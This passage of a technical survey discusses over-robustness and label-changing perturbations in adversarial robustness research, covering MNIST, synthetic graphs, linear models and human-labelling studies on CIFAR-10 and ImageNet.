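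The problem comes from how Tramèr and colleagues adapted an earlier model. In the original, from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time, and the weak features follow the recorded label. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate, while one that pools the weak features can exceed 99%, so high accuracy requires the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% accuracy on this task has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. Tramèr and colleagues moved the noise from the feature to the label, which removed the reason to use the weak features.

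A footnote in the paper suggests an alternative in which x₁ is hard for some kinds of classifier to learn, which would largely repair the argument. Without x₁, the best classifier combines x₂ with the weak features and matches the true class about 96.1% of the time, against 95.5% for x₂ alone. Using the weak features for this small gain makes it vulnerable to small changes. However, it would no longer reach the 1 − δ agreement stated in the lemma.

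Lemma 7 doesn't depend on any of this, so the explanation of over-robust models still holds. The explanation of *sensitivity* errors by weak but predictive features is also less secure than it was in 2020. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports that ordinary PGD images keep their false label about 95% of the time under random augmentations like those used in training. Attack images that rarely fool other networks return to the correct label about 86% of the time, so a large part of their effect probably comes from quirks of one network rather than predictive features of the data. According to the paper, most attacks probably involve both.

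### Overly robust features in MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues suggest one feature such a model could use, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. Among digits in general, this count presumably has little to do with whether a digit is an 8, since it depends on the pen and the size of the writing. But they describe it as fairly predictive of an 8 in MNIST, where all digits are scaled to a similar size. It is also very robust, because at a radius of 0.4 only pixels that start out grey can cross the threshold. If someone fades two strokes of an 8 until people read a 3, the count is still that of an 8. The paper gives no figure for how well the count predicts the label, and a single count can't tell ten digits apart.

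Mądry and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they examined their network's weights. The first layer of their robust MNIST model has 32 filters, small patterns of weights that the network slides across the image. It uses only three of them, and each of the three has a single nonzero weight. Such a filter scales each pixel, subtracts a constant and sets negative results to zero, so it ignores any pixel below some threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a radius of 0.3, an attacker can't raise a pixel that starts below 0.2 enough to produce a signal. A second robust network, trained from a different random start, had the same structure, while the ordinary network didn't. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found similar filters in another L-infinity robust MNIST network but not in networks trained against L1 or L2 changes.

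Thresholded pixels closely fit the description of an overly robust feature, for the same reasons as the rounding classifier. But they are only part of the mechanism. When Mądry and colleagues built these tricks into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test digit.

The artificial task still can't explain why real networks trained at radii below 0.1 are excessively invariant. At any radius below 0.5, sign(x₁) has higher robust accuracy than sign(x₂), so robust training doesn't favor the wrong feature until the radius is large enough to change labels.

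A more gradual version of the idea may come closer. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) studied linear regression with core features, which determine the output, and spurious features, which only correlate with it. An L-infinity attacker can shift a linear prediction by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. To predict ±1 from x₁ = ±½, a model needs a weight of 2, so the attacker can shift the prediction by up to 2ε. Predicting it from x₂ = ±1 takes a weight of 1, so the shift is at most ε. Robust training therefore favours putting weight on the feature with the larger scale. The paper found that L-infinity training relied on spurious features only when their scale exceeded that of the core features, and that this reliance increased with ε. It also tested twenty adversarially trained image models, which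 relied on backgrounds more than ordinary models did. Whether a similar gradual shift explains the MNIST networks trained at small radii is an open question, since nobody has measured it there.

### Training with rotations and shifts

A possible remedy in the artificial task is to randomise x₂ and the weak features during training. Only x₁ would then predict the label, and a model could no longer achieve a high robust score at a radius of 0.99. For digits, Tramèr and colleagues used small rotations and shifts, which change many pixels but not the label.

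They trained MNIST networks against an attacker who first moves the digit and then adds L-infinity noise of up to ε, for values of ε from 0 to 0.4. The attacker could rotate the digit by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels in each direction, limits taken from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017). For each training digit they drew ten random movements, ran 40 steps of PGD on each, and trained on the most damaging result. For testing, they ran 100 steps of PGD on every movement in a grid. The grid of Engstrom and colleagues has 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis, or 775 combinations per digit. For ε of 0.25 and above, training converged only if they started at 0.2 and increased ε in steps of 0.05.

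The paper presents the results as curves, without exact values. Robust accuracy fell as ε grew, so larger radii were harder to fit. On the images whose label people had changed at 0.4, networks trained with rotations and shifts agreed with people more often than networks trained without them. But when trained at large radii, they still agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

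Both changes are in the direction the explanation predicts, but the fall in robust accuracy has a rival explanation. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) had already shown that robustness to L-infinity noise can conflict with robustness to rotations even when no label changes. In its artificial task, a model resists noise by relying on one strong feature, and a small rotation can hide that feature among the others. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, training against several kinds of change usually lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points compared with training against each one separately. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports the same conflict on three datasets, although robustness to noise correlated with robustness to small local distortions. Engstrom and colleagues also found that attacks combining noise with movement are stronger than either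 alone. Some fall in robust accuracy was therefore likely whether or not MNIST has overly robust features.

The improved agreement with people is more informative, but it too may have a simpler cause. The networks trained with movement were less robust at large radii, and a network that resists less noise usually changes its answer more easily. A fair test would compare networks with equal robust accuracy, some trained with movement and some without. The networks trained with movement had also seen tilted and shifted digits, which the algorithm uses to build its label-changing images.

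Rotations and shifts also leave the proposed features largely intact. Moving an 8 barely changes its number of bright pixels, and the moved digit is still nearly black and white, so a threshold at 0.5 works as well as before. The experiment could only have weakened features that depend on where the ink lies in the image. This may be why the gap to the undefended network didn't close, but the experiment can't confirm it.

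The experiment therefore supports the claim that training data influence how much excess invariance a model learns. It is still a conjecture that cleaning MNIST created the responsible features. Testing this would require varying the properties that cleaning made uniform, such as contrast, stroke thickness and size, and checking whether a network can still score well at a radius of 0.4.

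## Experiments where the true label can be computed

The agreement rates on MNIST are based on 21 to 55 relabelled digits, because people have to provide every new label. In an artificial task with a known labelling rule, a computer can label any altered input. Researchers can then count sensitivity errors and invariance errors over thousands of inputs, and sometimes calculate the class-changing distance exactly. But they have to invent the rule, and a rule simple enough to compute may not match human vision.

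### Two spheres and a partly blind classifier

For the 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues took such a task from *Adversarial Spheres* by Justin Gilmer and colleagues (2018). Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre. The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer one 1.3. The true label is the sphere the point lies on, so a classifier can label every point correctly by checking whether its distance from the centre is above or below 1.15.

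The team tested a classifier with a deliberate defect: it ignores the last 10 coordinates. It computes the length of the vector formed by the first 490 and answers "inner" if that length is below a threshold b. The team set b halfway between the largest such length among the inner training points and the smallest among the outer ones.

For a random point, the ten hidden coordinates account for about 2% of the squared length. The visible length is therefore about 0.99 on the inner sphere and 1.29 on the outer one, which puts b at roughly 1.13. The classifier gets nearly 100% of test points right. It would misclassify a random outer point only if the hidden coordinates accounted for about a quarter of the squared length. The probability of that is below 10⁻²⁰, so a test set of random points would not reveal the defect.

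An attacker can construct such points directly. Both attacks in the paper end on one of the two spheres, so the altered point always has a true label.

A typical outer point has a visible length of 1.29 and a hidden length of 0.18. The attacker shrinks the visible coordinates until their length is just under 1.13, then stretches the hidden ones to a length of 0.64, which restores the total length to 1.3. The point has moved by about 0.49 and is still on the outer sphere, but the classifier now labels it "inner", which is a sensitivity error.

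A typical inner point has a visible length of 0.99 and a hidden length of 0.14. The attacker leaves the visible coordinates alone and stretches the hidden ones to a length of 0.84, which moves the point by about 0.70. The total length rises to 1.3, so the true label changes to "outer". The classifier's answer stays the same because it uses only the visible coordinates, so this is an invariance error.

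The attacks fail when the spheres swap roles. Every point on the inner sphere has a total length of 1, so its visible length is at most 1, which is below b, and the classifier labels it correctly. Moving an inner point along its own sphere therefore never changes the answer, and when an outer point moves to the inner sphere, the classifier always switches to the new, correct label.

All the classifier's mistakes are outer-sphere points with a visible length below b, and the two attacks reach these points from different starting places. A tester who ran only sensitivity attacks on a sample of mostly inner points would conclude that the classifier was almost flawless. Jacobsen and colleagues warn about this kind of unbalanced sample.

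They also use linear maps to explain why tests of sensitivity and tests of invariance can't replace each other. A linear map's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any change to the input, so it limits how sensitive the output is. Invariance depends on which directions the map shrinks to zero or nearly zero. A map that stretches every change only a little may have many such directions or none.

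The experiment illustrates the definitions clearly, but it isn't evidence that robust training causes invariance, because the team built the invariance in by hand. The choice of norm-ball radius also creates no conflict, because every point is exactly 0.3 from the other sphere.

### A graph whose true classes are known

Gosch and colleagues looked for both errors in trained graph neural networks. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations. The network predicts a node's class, such as a paper's subject, from the features of that node and the nodes around it. An attacker adds or deletes edges, and the size of an attack is usually measured by the number of edges changed, an L0 distance.

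People cannot tell by looking at an altered citation graph whether a paper now seems to belong to another subject. Researchers had mostly assumed that small changes preserve the class, which is risky because most nodes have only a few edges, so three or four changes can replace a node's entire neighbourhood.

Gosch and colleagues therefore generated graphs from a contextual stochastic block model, a recipe that adds nodes one at a time:

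1. A fair coin decides the class of the new node.
2. The node gets 21 features, drawn from a normal distribution centred on the mean of its class.
3. The node is joined to each existing node with a probability of 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't.

With 1,000 nodes, this gives an average of 3.9 edges per node, about 3.2 of them to nodes of the same class. The team chose these figures to match Cora, a standard citation dataset. A parameter K sets the distance between the two class means in standard deviations. At K = 0.1 the features carry almost no information about the class, and at K = 5 they are nearly enough to determine it without the edges. For each K, the team generated ten training graphs and tested 1,000 new nodes on each, adding them one at a time.

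Because the process that generates the graph is known, Gosch and colleagues could calculate the probability of each class given a node's features, its edges and the labels of the existing nodes. They used the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the more probable class, as the reference instead of a human panel.

An edge is 4.2 times as likely within a class as between classes, so each neighbour multiplies the odds of its own class by about 4.2. Suppose a node has three neighbours of its own class and one of the other, and its features favour its own class by 1.65 to 1, a typical value at K = 1. The odds are then 4.2² × 1.65, or about 29 to 1. Each new edge to the other class divides the odds by 4.2. They are still 1.65 to 1 after two such edges but 0.39 to 1 after a third, which changes the most probable class, so this node's class-changing distance is three edges.

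Gosch and colleagues prove that only adding an edge to the other class or deleting one to the same class shifts a node's odds toward the other class, and that both changes shift the odds equally. One can therefore calculate exactly the smallest number of changes that alters the node's class. They counted how many test nodes changed class under different limits on the number of edge changes.

| Edge changes allowed | K = 0.5 | K = 1.0 | K = 2.0 | K = 3.0 | K = 5.0 |
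|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Degree | 60.0% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Degree plus 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

At K = 1.0, three changes are enough to change the true label of 46.8% of nodes, and a budget of degree plus two is enough for 99.4%. So a model that keeps the same prediction across the larger budget can be right throughout it for at most 0.6% of nodes. Budgets of this size are common in the field.

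Some researchers had tried to rule out such changes by requiring an attack to preserve a property of the whole graph, such as how many nodes have each degree. Gosch and colleagues show that this requirement doesn't prevent them. An attack can take one edge between two nodes of the first class and one between two nodes of the second, and swap one endpoint of each. Both edges then run between classes, but every node keeps its degree. In a second family of synthetic graphs, which have a few highly connected nodes, adding this requirement to an attack barely changed the results.

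### How much measured robustness is over-robustness

To measure the problem in trained models, Gosch and colleagues count the edge changes that a model f withstands at each test node, divide by the node's degree, and average over the nodes. This gives the conventional robustness R(f). They then repeat the calculation with the reference classifier g, counting only changes that leave the true class unaltered, which gives R(f, g). The over-robustness is the part of the first number that the second doesn't explain:

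$$R^{\text{over}} = 1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

Suppose a node has four edges and the model keeps its answer through four changes, but the true class switches at the third. The model should have kept its answer through only the first two. If every node were like this one, the over-robustness would be 50%.

The result depends heavily on the attack. To find over-robustness, the team used a deliberately weak attack that joins a node to members of the other class whose features most resemble its own. The true class changes as quickly as under any attack, but the model gets as little warning as possible. Nettack is much stronger and picks edges that fool a simplified substitute model. GR-BCD is stronger still, because it uses the gradients of the model under attack. The results at K = 0.5, with a budget equal to the node's degree, were:

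| Model | Test accuracy | Over-robustness, weak attack | Over-robustness, Nettack | Over-robustness, GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 71.5% | 30.3% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| The same with label propagation | 86.1% | 20.9% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Label propagation alone | 89.2% | 13.7% | 5.4% | not tested |
| Network that ignores edges | 57.2% | 35.6% | 26.4% | not tested |

A graph convolutional network is a common design that repeatedly averages features over neighbouring nodes. Under the weak attack, 30.3% of its measured robustness was over-robustness. The network in the last row uses only a node's own features, so changing edges cannot alter its prediction, and its 35.6% is the maximum for this attack. The five other graph networks in the study were also fairly close to this maximum.

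Label propagation passes known labels along the edges, so a node takes on the labels common around it. Applying it to the convolutional network's predictions lowered over-robustness to 20.9%, probably because the network receives the features of a new neighbour but not its label. When the features are uninformative, the network often can't detect that the neighbour belongs to the other class.

Label propagation also raised test accuracy by almost 15 points at K = 0.5. It lowered accuracy slightly once the features were highly informative, for example from 94.0% to 93.2% at K = 3. In that range, edges matter less and over-robustness is already low.

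At K = 0.5, the convolutional network's accuracy was 71.5%, far below the Bayes-optimal classifier's 90.3%, so part of its over-robustness may come from failing to learn how to use the edges. That failure can't explain all of it, because at K = 2 the network's accuracy was much closer to the optimum (90.8% against 94.7%), and its over-robustness under the weak attack was still 14.1%, compared with a ceiling of 19.3%.

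Gosch and colleagues also tested real citation graphs, which have no reference classifier. On the Cora-ML graph, the prediction for a node with a single edge typically stayed the same after more than ten edge changes. In the synthetic graphs with K up to 3, a node's true class changes, on average, after at most as many edge changes as the node has edges. This makes over-robustness on Cora-ML plausible, but the team presents it only as a conjecture.

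### When over-robustness changes a ranking

Over-robustness would not distort comparisons between models if it inflated every model's score equally. Gosch and colleagues ranked their models by conventional robustness and again by a measure that stops counting when the true class changes. Under the strongest attacks, the two rankings agreed except where models were very close. Under a weak attack that adds random edges to the other class, the rankings differed a lot. Label propagation was always the least robust method by the conventional measure, but it was the most robust by the second measure for K up to 0.5.

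A strong attack usually changes the model's answer before the true class changes, so over-robustness has little effect on the score. This limits the practical harm of choosing between models by their conventional robustness, if it is measured with a strong attack.

However, this reassurance applies only to models that strong attacks can still fool. The network that ignores edges withstands Nettack completely, and 26.4% of its robustness is over-robustness even under that attack. Gosch and colleagues expect any model that resists Nettack across the budget to have the same problem. Strong attacks therefore do less to make the ranking of models reliable as defences improve.

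This matters for robust training on graphs, which the study didn't test. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports up to a fourfold gain in robustness over standard training, measured by the loss of accuracy under attack. That measure can't distinguish useful robustness from over-robustness. The paper does call earlier sets of allowed changes "overly permissive and unrealistic", and it limits the changes at each node as well as in the whole graph. It also points out that in an older experimental setup, where the test nodes are already part of the training graph, a model can achieve perfect robustness by memorising that graph.

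The meaning of "true class" is also disputable here, because the reference classifier outputs the class that the evidence favours. If someone adds false citations to a physics paper, the evidence may favour biology, but the paper is still about physics, and a model that keeps its answer is right. Gosch and colleagues consider a different case, in which an attacker takes over a social media account and tries to stay undetected. The account's real nature has then changed, and a model that ignores the new connections fails to detect this. The 46.8% figure counts both situations as changes of class, so the harm from over-robustness depends on the application.

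Some graph tasks avoid this ambiguity because the label can be computed from the graph itself. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tests networks on counting small patterns, such as loops of four nodes. After any change to the edges, a program can recount the patterns. The paper also defines a restricted set of changes that preserve the count, so any change in the network's answer within that set is an error.

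### A theorem about optimising everything at once

Gosch and colleagues prove that accuracy and both kinds of robustness need not conflict for a node newly added to a graph. They combine three losses in one objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(f)+\lambda\left[\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}(f,g)+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{over}}(f,g)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary error. The second is the probability that an attacker can change the model's answer without changing the reference's, and the third is the probability that an attacker can change the reference's answer without changing the model's. Both count only nodes where the model and the reference agree before the attack. By the theorem, if the reference g is Bayes-optimal and the models available to training include a Bayes-optimal classifier, then every model that minimises the objective is Bayes-optimal, whatever the weights λ.

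The proof is similar to that of Suggala and colleagues. Except at exact ties, which have probability zero, a Bayes-optimal model matches g on both altered and unaltered graphs. Both of its robustness losses are therefore zero, so a model with higher ordinary error cannot make up for it with lower robustness losses.

When all the weights are positive, a minimiser must also have no robustness losses. This rules out the patchwise-constant classifier that Suggala and colleagues' theorem allowed.

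The objective has to include the ordinary error, because minimising the robustness losses alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. Gosch and colleagues prove this using a two-class model that always gives the opposite of the reference's answer. Both of its robustness losses are zero, because they count only nodes that the model initially gets right.

The assumption about the available models probably fails for the networks in the experiments, because the Bayes-optimal classifier uses the neighbours' labels and the six graph networks don't receive those labels as input. Gosch and colleagues leave open whether common designs can represent the optimal classifier. Label propagation supplies the missing labels, which is consistent with the improvement it brought.

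For images, it is harder to argue that a classifier that is optimal on the data is also correct on altered inputs. In the synthetic graphs, every pattern of edges has some chance of occurring, so optimality on the data also determines the answer for altered graphs. Similarly, according to *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples if the data cover every possible input, but can have them otherwise. MNIST probably contains nothing like the altered digits, so two classifiers could both be optimal on it and still label every altered digit differently.

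The theorem still holds for images if the available models include the reference itself, but for images the reference is human vision, so human labels are needed again.

### Splitting robust error in a linear task

Vilucchio and colleagues study a simpler task in which almost everything can be calculated. The true label is the sign of a score, computed by multiplying each input coordinate by its weight in a list w\* and adding the results. The model does the same with its own weights ŵ. A perturbation that changes the model's answer is *consistent* if it leaves the true score unchanged, and *inconsistent* otherwise. A consistent perturbation moves the input parallel to the true boundary, so it can change the model's score only through the part of ŵ perpendicular to w\*.

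For Euclidean distance, let ρ be the length of that part divided by the whole length of ŵ. It is 0 for a perfectly aligned model and 1 for one with no correlation with the true rule. If the inputs are normally distributed and the labels contain no noise, then

$$E^{\text{cns}}(\varepsilon)=E^{\text{rob}}(\rho\,\varepsilon)\quad\text{and}\quad \rho\,E^{\text{rob}}(\varepsilon)\le E^{\text{cns}}(\varepsilon)\le E^{\text{rob}}(\varepsilon)$$

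where E^rob is the standard robust error and E^cns is the consistent robust error. Restricting the attacker in this way has the same effect as shrinking the ball by the factor ρ.

The paper gives no single percentage for the split because it depends on the model and the radius, but the formulas make it easy to calculate. The table assumes inputs that vary equally in all directions and a Euclidean radius equal to their standard deviation in any one direction. All three robust errors include inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. The fourth column, for perturbations that keep the true label but may change the score, isn't in the paper but follows from plane geometry, because only the directions of the two weight lists matter.

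| Correlation between model and true rule | Ordinary error | Standard robust error | Only label-preserving perturbations | Only score-preserving perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 75% | 74% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 68% | 63% | 37% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 68% | 57% | 12% |
| 1 | 0% | 68% | 0% | 0% |

Consistent attacks account for 93% of the standard robust error at a correlation of 0.5 but only 18% at 0.99. The standard robust error barely changes as the model improves. Even the perfect model has an error of 68%, because that share of inputs lies within the attack radius of the true boundary.

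At a correlation of 0.99, attacks that preserve the label can still produce an error of 57%, so the other 82% should not all be attributed to changed labels. An attacker can push an input almost up to the true boundary without crossing it, and near the boundary even a slight misalignment makes the model wrong. Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the score fixed is stricter than keeping the label, so their measure is a lower bound on errors with an unchanged label. Judging by the table, this bound can be very loose when the radius is large.

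In this symmetrical case, invariance errors, which Vilucchio and colleagues don't measure, can be derived from the geometry. A reflection that swaps the two weight lists turns every sensitivity error into an invariance error and vice versa. The two are therefore equally common when starting from correctly classified inputs, at about 52% each for a correlation of 0.99. A linear model of this kind can't trade one for the other. Better alignment shrinks the region where the model is wrong, but the worst-case errors stay high until the alignment is perfect.

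More training data lowered both standard and consistent error, and consistent error fell faster. Perfect alignment is impossible with a limited number of examples per input dimension, so some vulnerability to consistent attacks always remains. If the Euclidean radius and the imperfect alignment are fixed, and each input's length stays about the same, the probability that a consistent attack exists approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows.

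Over the plotted range, using more features than the task needs lowered the overall consistent error but raised the part that comes from inputs the model initially got right. Both trends reverse when the number of features becomes extremely large. The plotted trends also appeared in a small neural network.

Experiments on MNIST's 0s and 1s gave broadly similar results. The labels came from a linear rule fitted to the images, because the method needs a score for every altered input. Since this rule replaced human judgment, the experiments can't show whether people would still see an altered 0 as a 0.

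### Comparison with the altered digits

The synthetic graph and MNIST results both show that commonly used budgets can contain many label changes. The MNIST estimates are only lower bounds, whereas the graph figures come from an optimal search and reach nearly 100% at the largest budget when the features carry little information about the class.

The results differ most clearly on what causes over-robustness. On MNIST it increased with the radius of adversarial training, but the graph networks were over-robust after ordinary training, so robust training isn't necessary for it. The graph networks seem to have lacked information, since adding labels helped, and the spheres classifier lacked ten coordinates by design. Missing input can't explain an MNIST network's errors, because the network receives every pixel that a person sees, although training can make it discard some of that information.

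The two settings also differ in whether the usual score is reliable. Strong attacks preserved the ranking of graph models, but the two most robust MNIST models at a radius of 0.3 agreed with people least often. These results conflict less than they seem to, because those MNIST models withstand strong attacks over most of the ball, and Gosch and colleagues expect high over-robustness in that situation.

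None of the percentages carry over to images. The 46.8% depends on how much more often edges join nodes of the same class than nodes of different classes, and the split of robust error depends on the angle between two weight vectors. Neither quantity has a counterpart that can be calculated for images. Gosch and colleagues point out that when data lie on both sides of a misplaced boundary, an over-robust region for one class is a region of ordinary adversarial examples for the other, so a conventional attack starting from the other class can find it. This happens on the spheres. If one side has no data, as is probably the case for the altered digits, only a test for invariance errors can detect the mistake.

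## Whether the same happens on natural images

No computer can determine a photograph's true label, so researchers again have to ask people what an altered image shows. The usual norm balls are also much smaller than on MNIST, with an L-infinity radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Some photographs change label within 8/255, but the studies so far don't measure how often robust models miss the change.

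### Repainting a small object

In the 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues replaced the ball in an ImageNet photograph labelled "tennis ball" with a strawberry, which changed the image by an L2 distance of 23.2. For comparison, they showed a version with a nearly invisible change at a distance of 24.3. They concede that the example is ambiguous because the photograph contains two objects. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at a distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22. Random noise at the same distances left both photographs looking unchanged. Neither paper reports human labels or model predictions for these illustrations.

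A large change to a few pixels can have the same L2 length as a tiny change to all of them. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values. Suppose that repainting an object changes each of a pixel's three colour values by 0.5. Every repainted pixel then adds 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 to the squared distance, and the number of pixels that fit within a distance of 19 is

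$$\frac{19^2}{0.75}\approx 481$$

The pineapple fits in a square of 22 by 22 pixels, about 1% of the picture. Noise with the same L2 norm, spread over the whole picture, changes each pixel value by about 0.05. A classifier that kept its label under the noise and changed it for the pineapple would be right both times but would fail a robustness test at radius 19.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that this must happen in any dataset with small objects, because a small L2 change can cover one. They are right, but the radius needed depends on the object's size, since the area an attacker can repaint grows with the square of the radius. Tsipras and colleagues trained at an L2 radius of 1 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into broad ones such as "dog" and "bird". By the same calculation, an attacker could repaint 1.3 pixels at that radius. The ImageNet certificates at a radius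 of 0.14 allow even less. The replaced objects therefore show what would go wrong if models became robust at a distance of about 20. Tramèr and colleagues expected the tradeoff to appear on ImageNet only once models had become much more robust.

A small L-infinity ball rules out such replacements, because it limits the change to every pixel however small the object is. An attacker has to use faint patterns instead. Tramèr and colleagues cite an example by Co and colleagues (2018), in which a pattern of size 16/255 makes an image of a cat look like a printed shower curtain. Both are ImageNet classes, and random noise of the same size doesn't have this effect. But 16/255 is four times the usual ImageNet radius.

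### Larger balls on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 by 32 pixels, and people have labelled altered versions of them at several radii. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) attacked the robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues on 100 test photographs. They used PGD at an L-infinity distance of 0.1, or about 25/255, to make two versions of each photograph. They also raised one version's structural similarity to the original, a standard score for how alike two pictures look, and lowered the other's. In a second study they fixed the L2 distance at 6, which is a similar overall size, since changing all 3,072 colour values by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of 5.5.

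Separate groups of 25 to 38 people labelled the unaltered photographs and each altered version. They chose one of the ten classes and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Photographs | L-infinity 0.1: accuracy | Confidence | L2 6: accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91% | 4.45 | 93% | 4.31 |
| Attacked, similarity raised | 79% | 3.98 | 89% | 4.37 |
| Attacked, similarity lowered | 36% | 3.04 | 57% | 2.97 |

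Tramèr and colleagues cite this as evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people. Accuracy fell a lot, from 91% to 36%, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether people saw a different object or just couldn't recognize the original. They had to choose a class in either case, and their confidence fell by almost a third.

In the same paper's MNIST experiment, a team member edited 75 digits by hand, changing 35 pixels on average, until both people and the network should misread them. People gave the original label only 3% of the time, and their confidence stayed high at 4.19, so they evidently saw a different digit. On the photographs, by contrast, many of the wrong answers were probably guesses about images whose proper label is ⊥.

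The two attacked versions were equally far from the original in L-infinity distance, yet people's accuracy on them differed by 43 points. Structural similarity thus captured something that the norm missed, but it isn't a reliable replacement. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested whether norms of every order, structural similarity, or distances computed by a deep network matched human judgements, and none did. The paper also surveyed 32 studies of attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because other papers had.

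Attacking a robust network well beyond its training radius produces clearer pictures of a new class. Tsipras and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at an L-infinity radius of 4/255, then ran PGD on them at 0.125, or about 32/255. The resulting pictures could often pass for the new class, whereas PGD on an ordinary network produced what looked like a noisy copy of the original photograph. Blending the original with the picture from a robust network gave a smooth transition between the two classes. Tsipras and colleagues judged the pictures by eye. They note that a distance this large can change the true class, so training against such attacks would be impossible.

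Tramèr and colleagues suggest that this method could automate the search for label-changing images beyond MNIST. But PGD follows a particular network's gradient until that network's prediction changes. If people also see the new class, the prediction is correct, and the image could expose an invariance error only in another model that still predicts the old label. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that defences trained at 32/255 might be such models.

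Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) summarise the usual view of these radii in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. They describe changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible, so the human label stays the same. At 16/255 some attacked photographs look partly like another class, and at 32/255 many change label. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues also relate the risk of a label change to a photograph's contrast, which is another reason to doubt that one radius suits a whole dataset.

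### People's labels at the standard radius

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the usual view at 8/255. They had trained the most robust CIFAR-10 model of its time, a network with 366 million weights that saw 500 million training images, mostly synthetic. It correctly labelled 93.68% of the 10,000 test photographs when they were unaltered and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The team looked at the 2,629 attacked photographs that the model mislabelled.

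Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled all 2,629 attacked images, choosing among the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. The three people also labelled the unaltered versions. The team called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

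The team called 39% of the invalid images deceptive, meaning that most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. They describe these as clear pictures of another class. In the rest, which they called ambiguous, no object was clearly visible. As shares of the whole test set, the results are:

| Attacked version of a test photograph | Number | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives the original label (not shown to people) | 7,371 | 73.7% |
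| Model is wrong, original class still recognisable | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Model is wrong, no clear object | about 443 | 4.4% |
| Model and most people give the same new label | about 284 | 2.8% |

So about 7% of test photographs have an unrecognisable or misleading version within 8/255, and about 3% have one that looks like a different class. Only the 3% can be compared with the MNIST rates of 14% to 26% at a radius of 0.3 and up to 88% at 0.4, and only loosely, because the MNIST images were made to change the human label, while AutoAttack is designed only to change the model's answer. A search for images that change the human label might find many more within 8/255.

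The validity rule also differs from the MNIST rule. If one person confidently called an image a horse and the other three labellers called it a dog, the image would count as valid even though the most common answer had changed. The true number of label changes among the 2,629 could therefore be higher than 284.

Other features of the study could make it lower. The model misclassified 6.32% of the unaltered photographs, so about 632 of the 2,629 were errors before any attack. AutoAttack normally leaves such photographs unchanged, and some of the deceptive images may be originals whose recorded label people would dispute. The average person was right on about 64% of the attacked images, which the team reports as 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. If that means percentage points, people misread about 11% of the unaltered versions, or roughly 300.

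The panel also had only three people, all from the research team. They knew the images had fooled the team's model, which might have made them more suspicious of the obvious answer. GPT-4 was right on only 44% of the attacked images, so it was a weak substitute for a fourth person. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the panel was small and have put some of the images in a public quiz to collect more labels. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the pictures they print, including one where a horse has turned into what looks like a dog, are hard to reconcile with the claim that 8/255 never changes what people see.

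The usual view probably lasted so long because most attacked images at this radius look unchanged. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed with meaningless noise. As a network becomes more robust, noise stops working, and the changes that still succeed are more likely to be ones people notice. The ball of radius 8/255 always contained images with such changes, but attacks on weaker models could succeed without them.

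Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports a similar observation for a different kind of model, which combines predictions from many layers of a network. He showed a lecture audience two images attacked within 8/255 and gave them a short list of classes. They mostly chose the model's wrong answers, "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea. An informal poll on two selected images can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that the effect isn't limited to one model.

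Fort mainly discussed an error in an earlier attack on the same defence. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited each round's change to 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of from the original photograph, so the total change could reach 160/255. Because almost any photograph can change class at that distance, any claim about label changes inside a ball needs to be checked for this mistake.

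### Correct switches counted as errors

The 284 deceptive images are label-changing, but none is an invariance error by the model that Bartoldson and colleagues tested, because the model changed its answer along with most of the people. The images still count as sensitivity adversarial examples under the formal definition.

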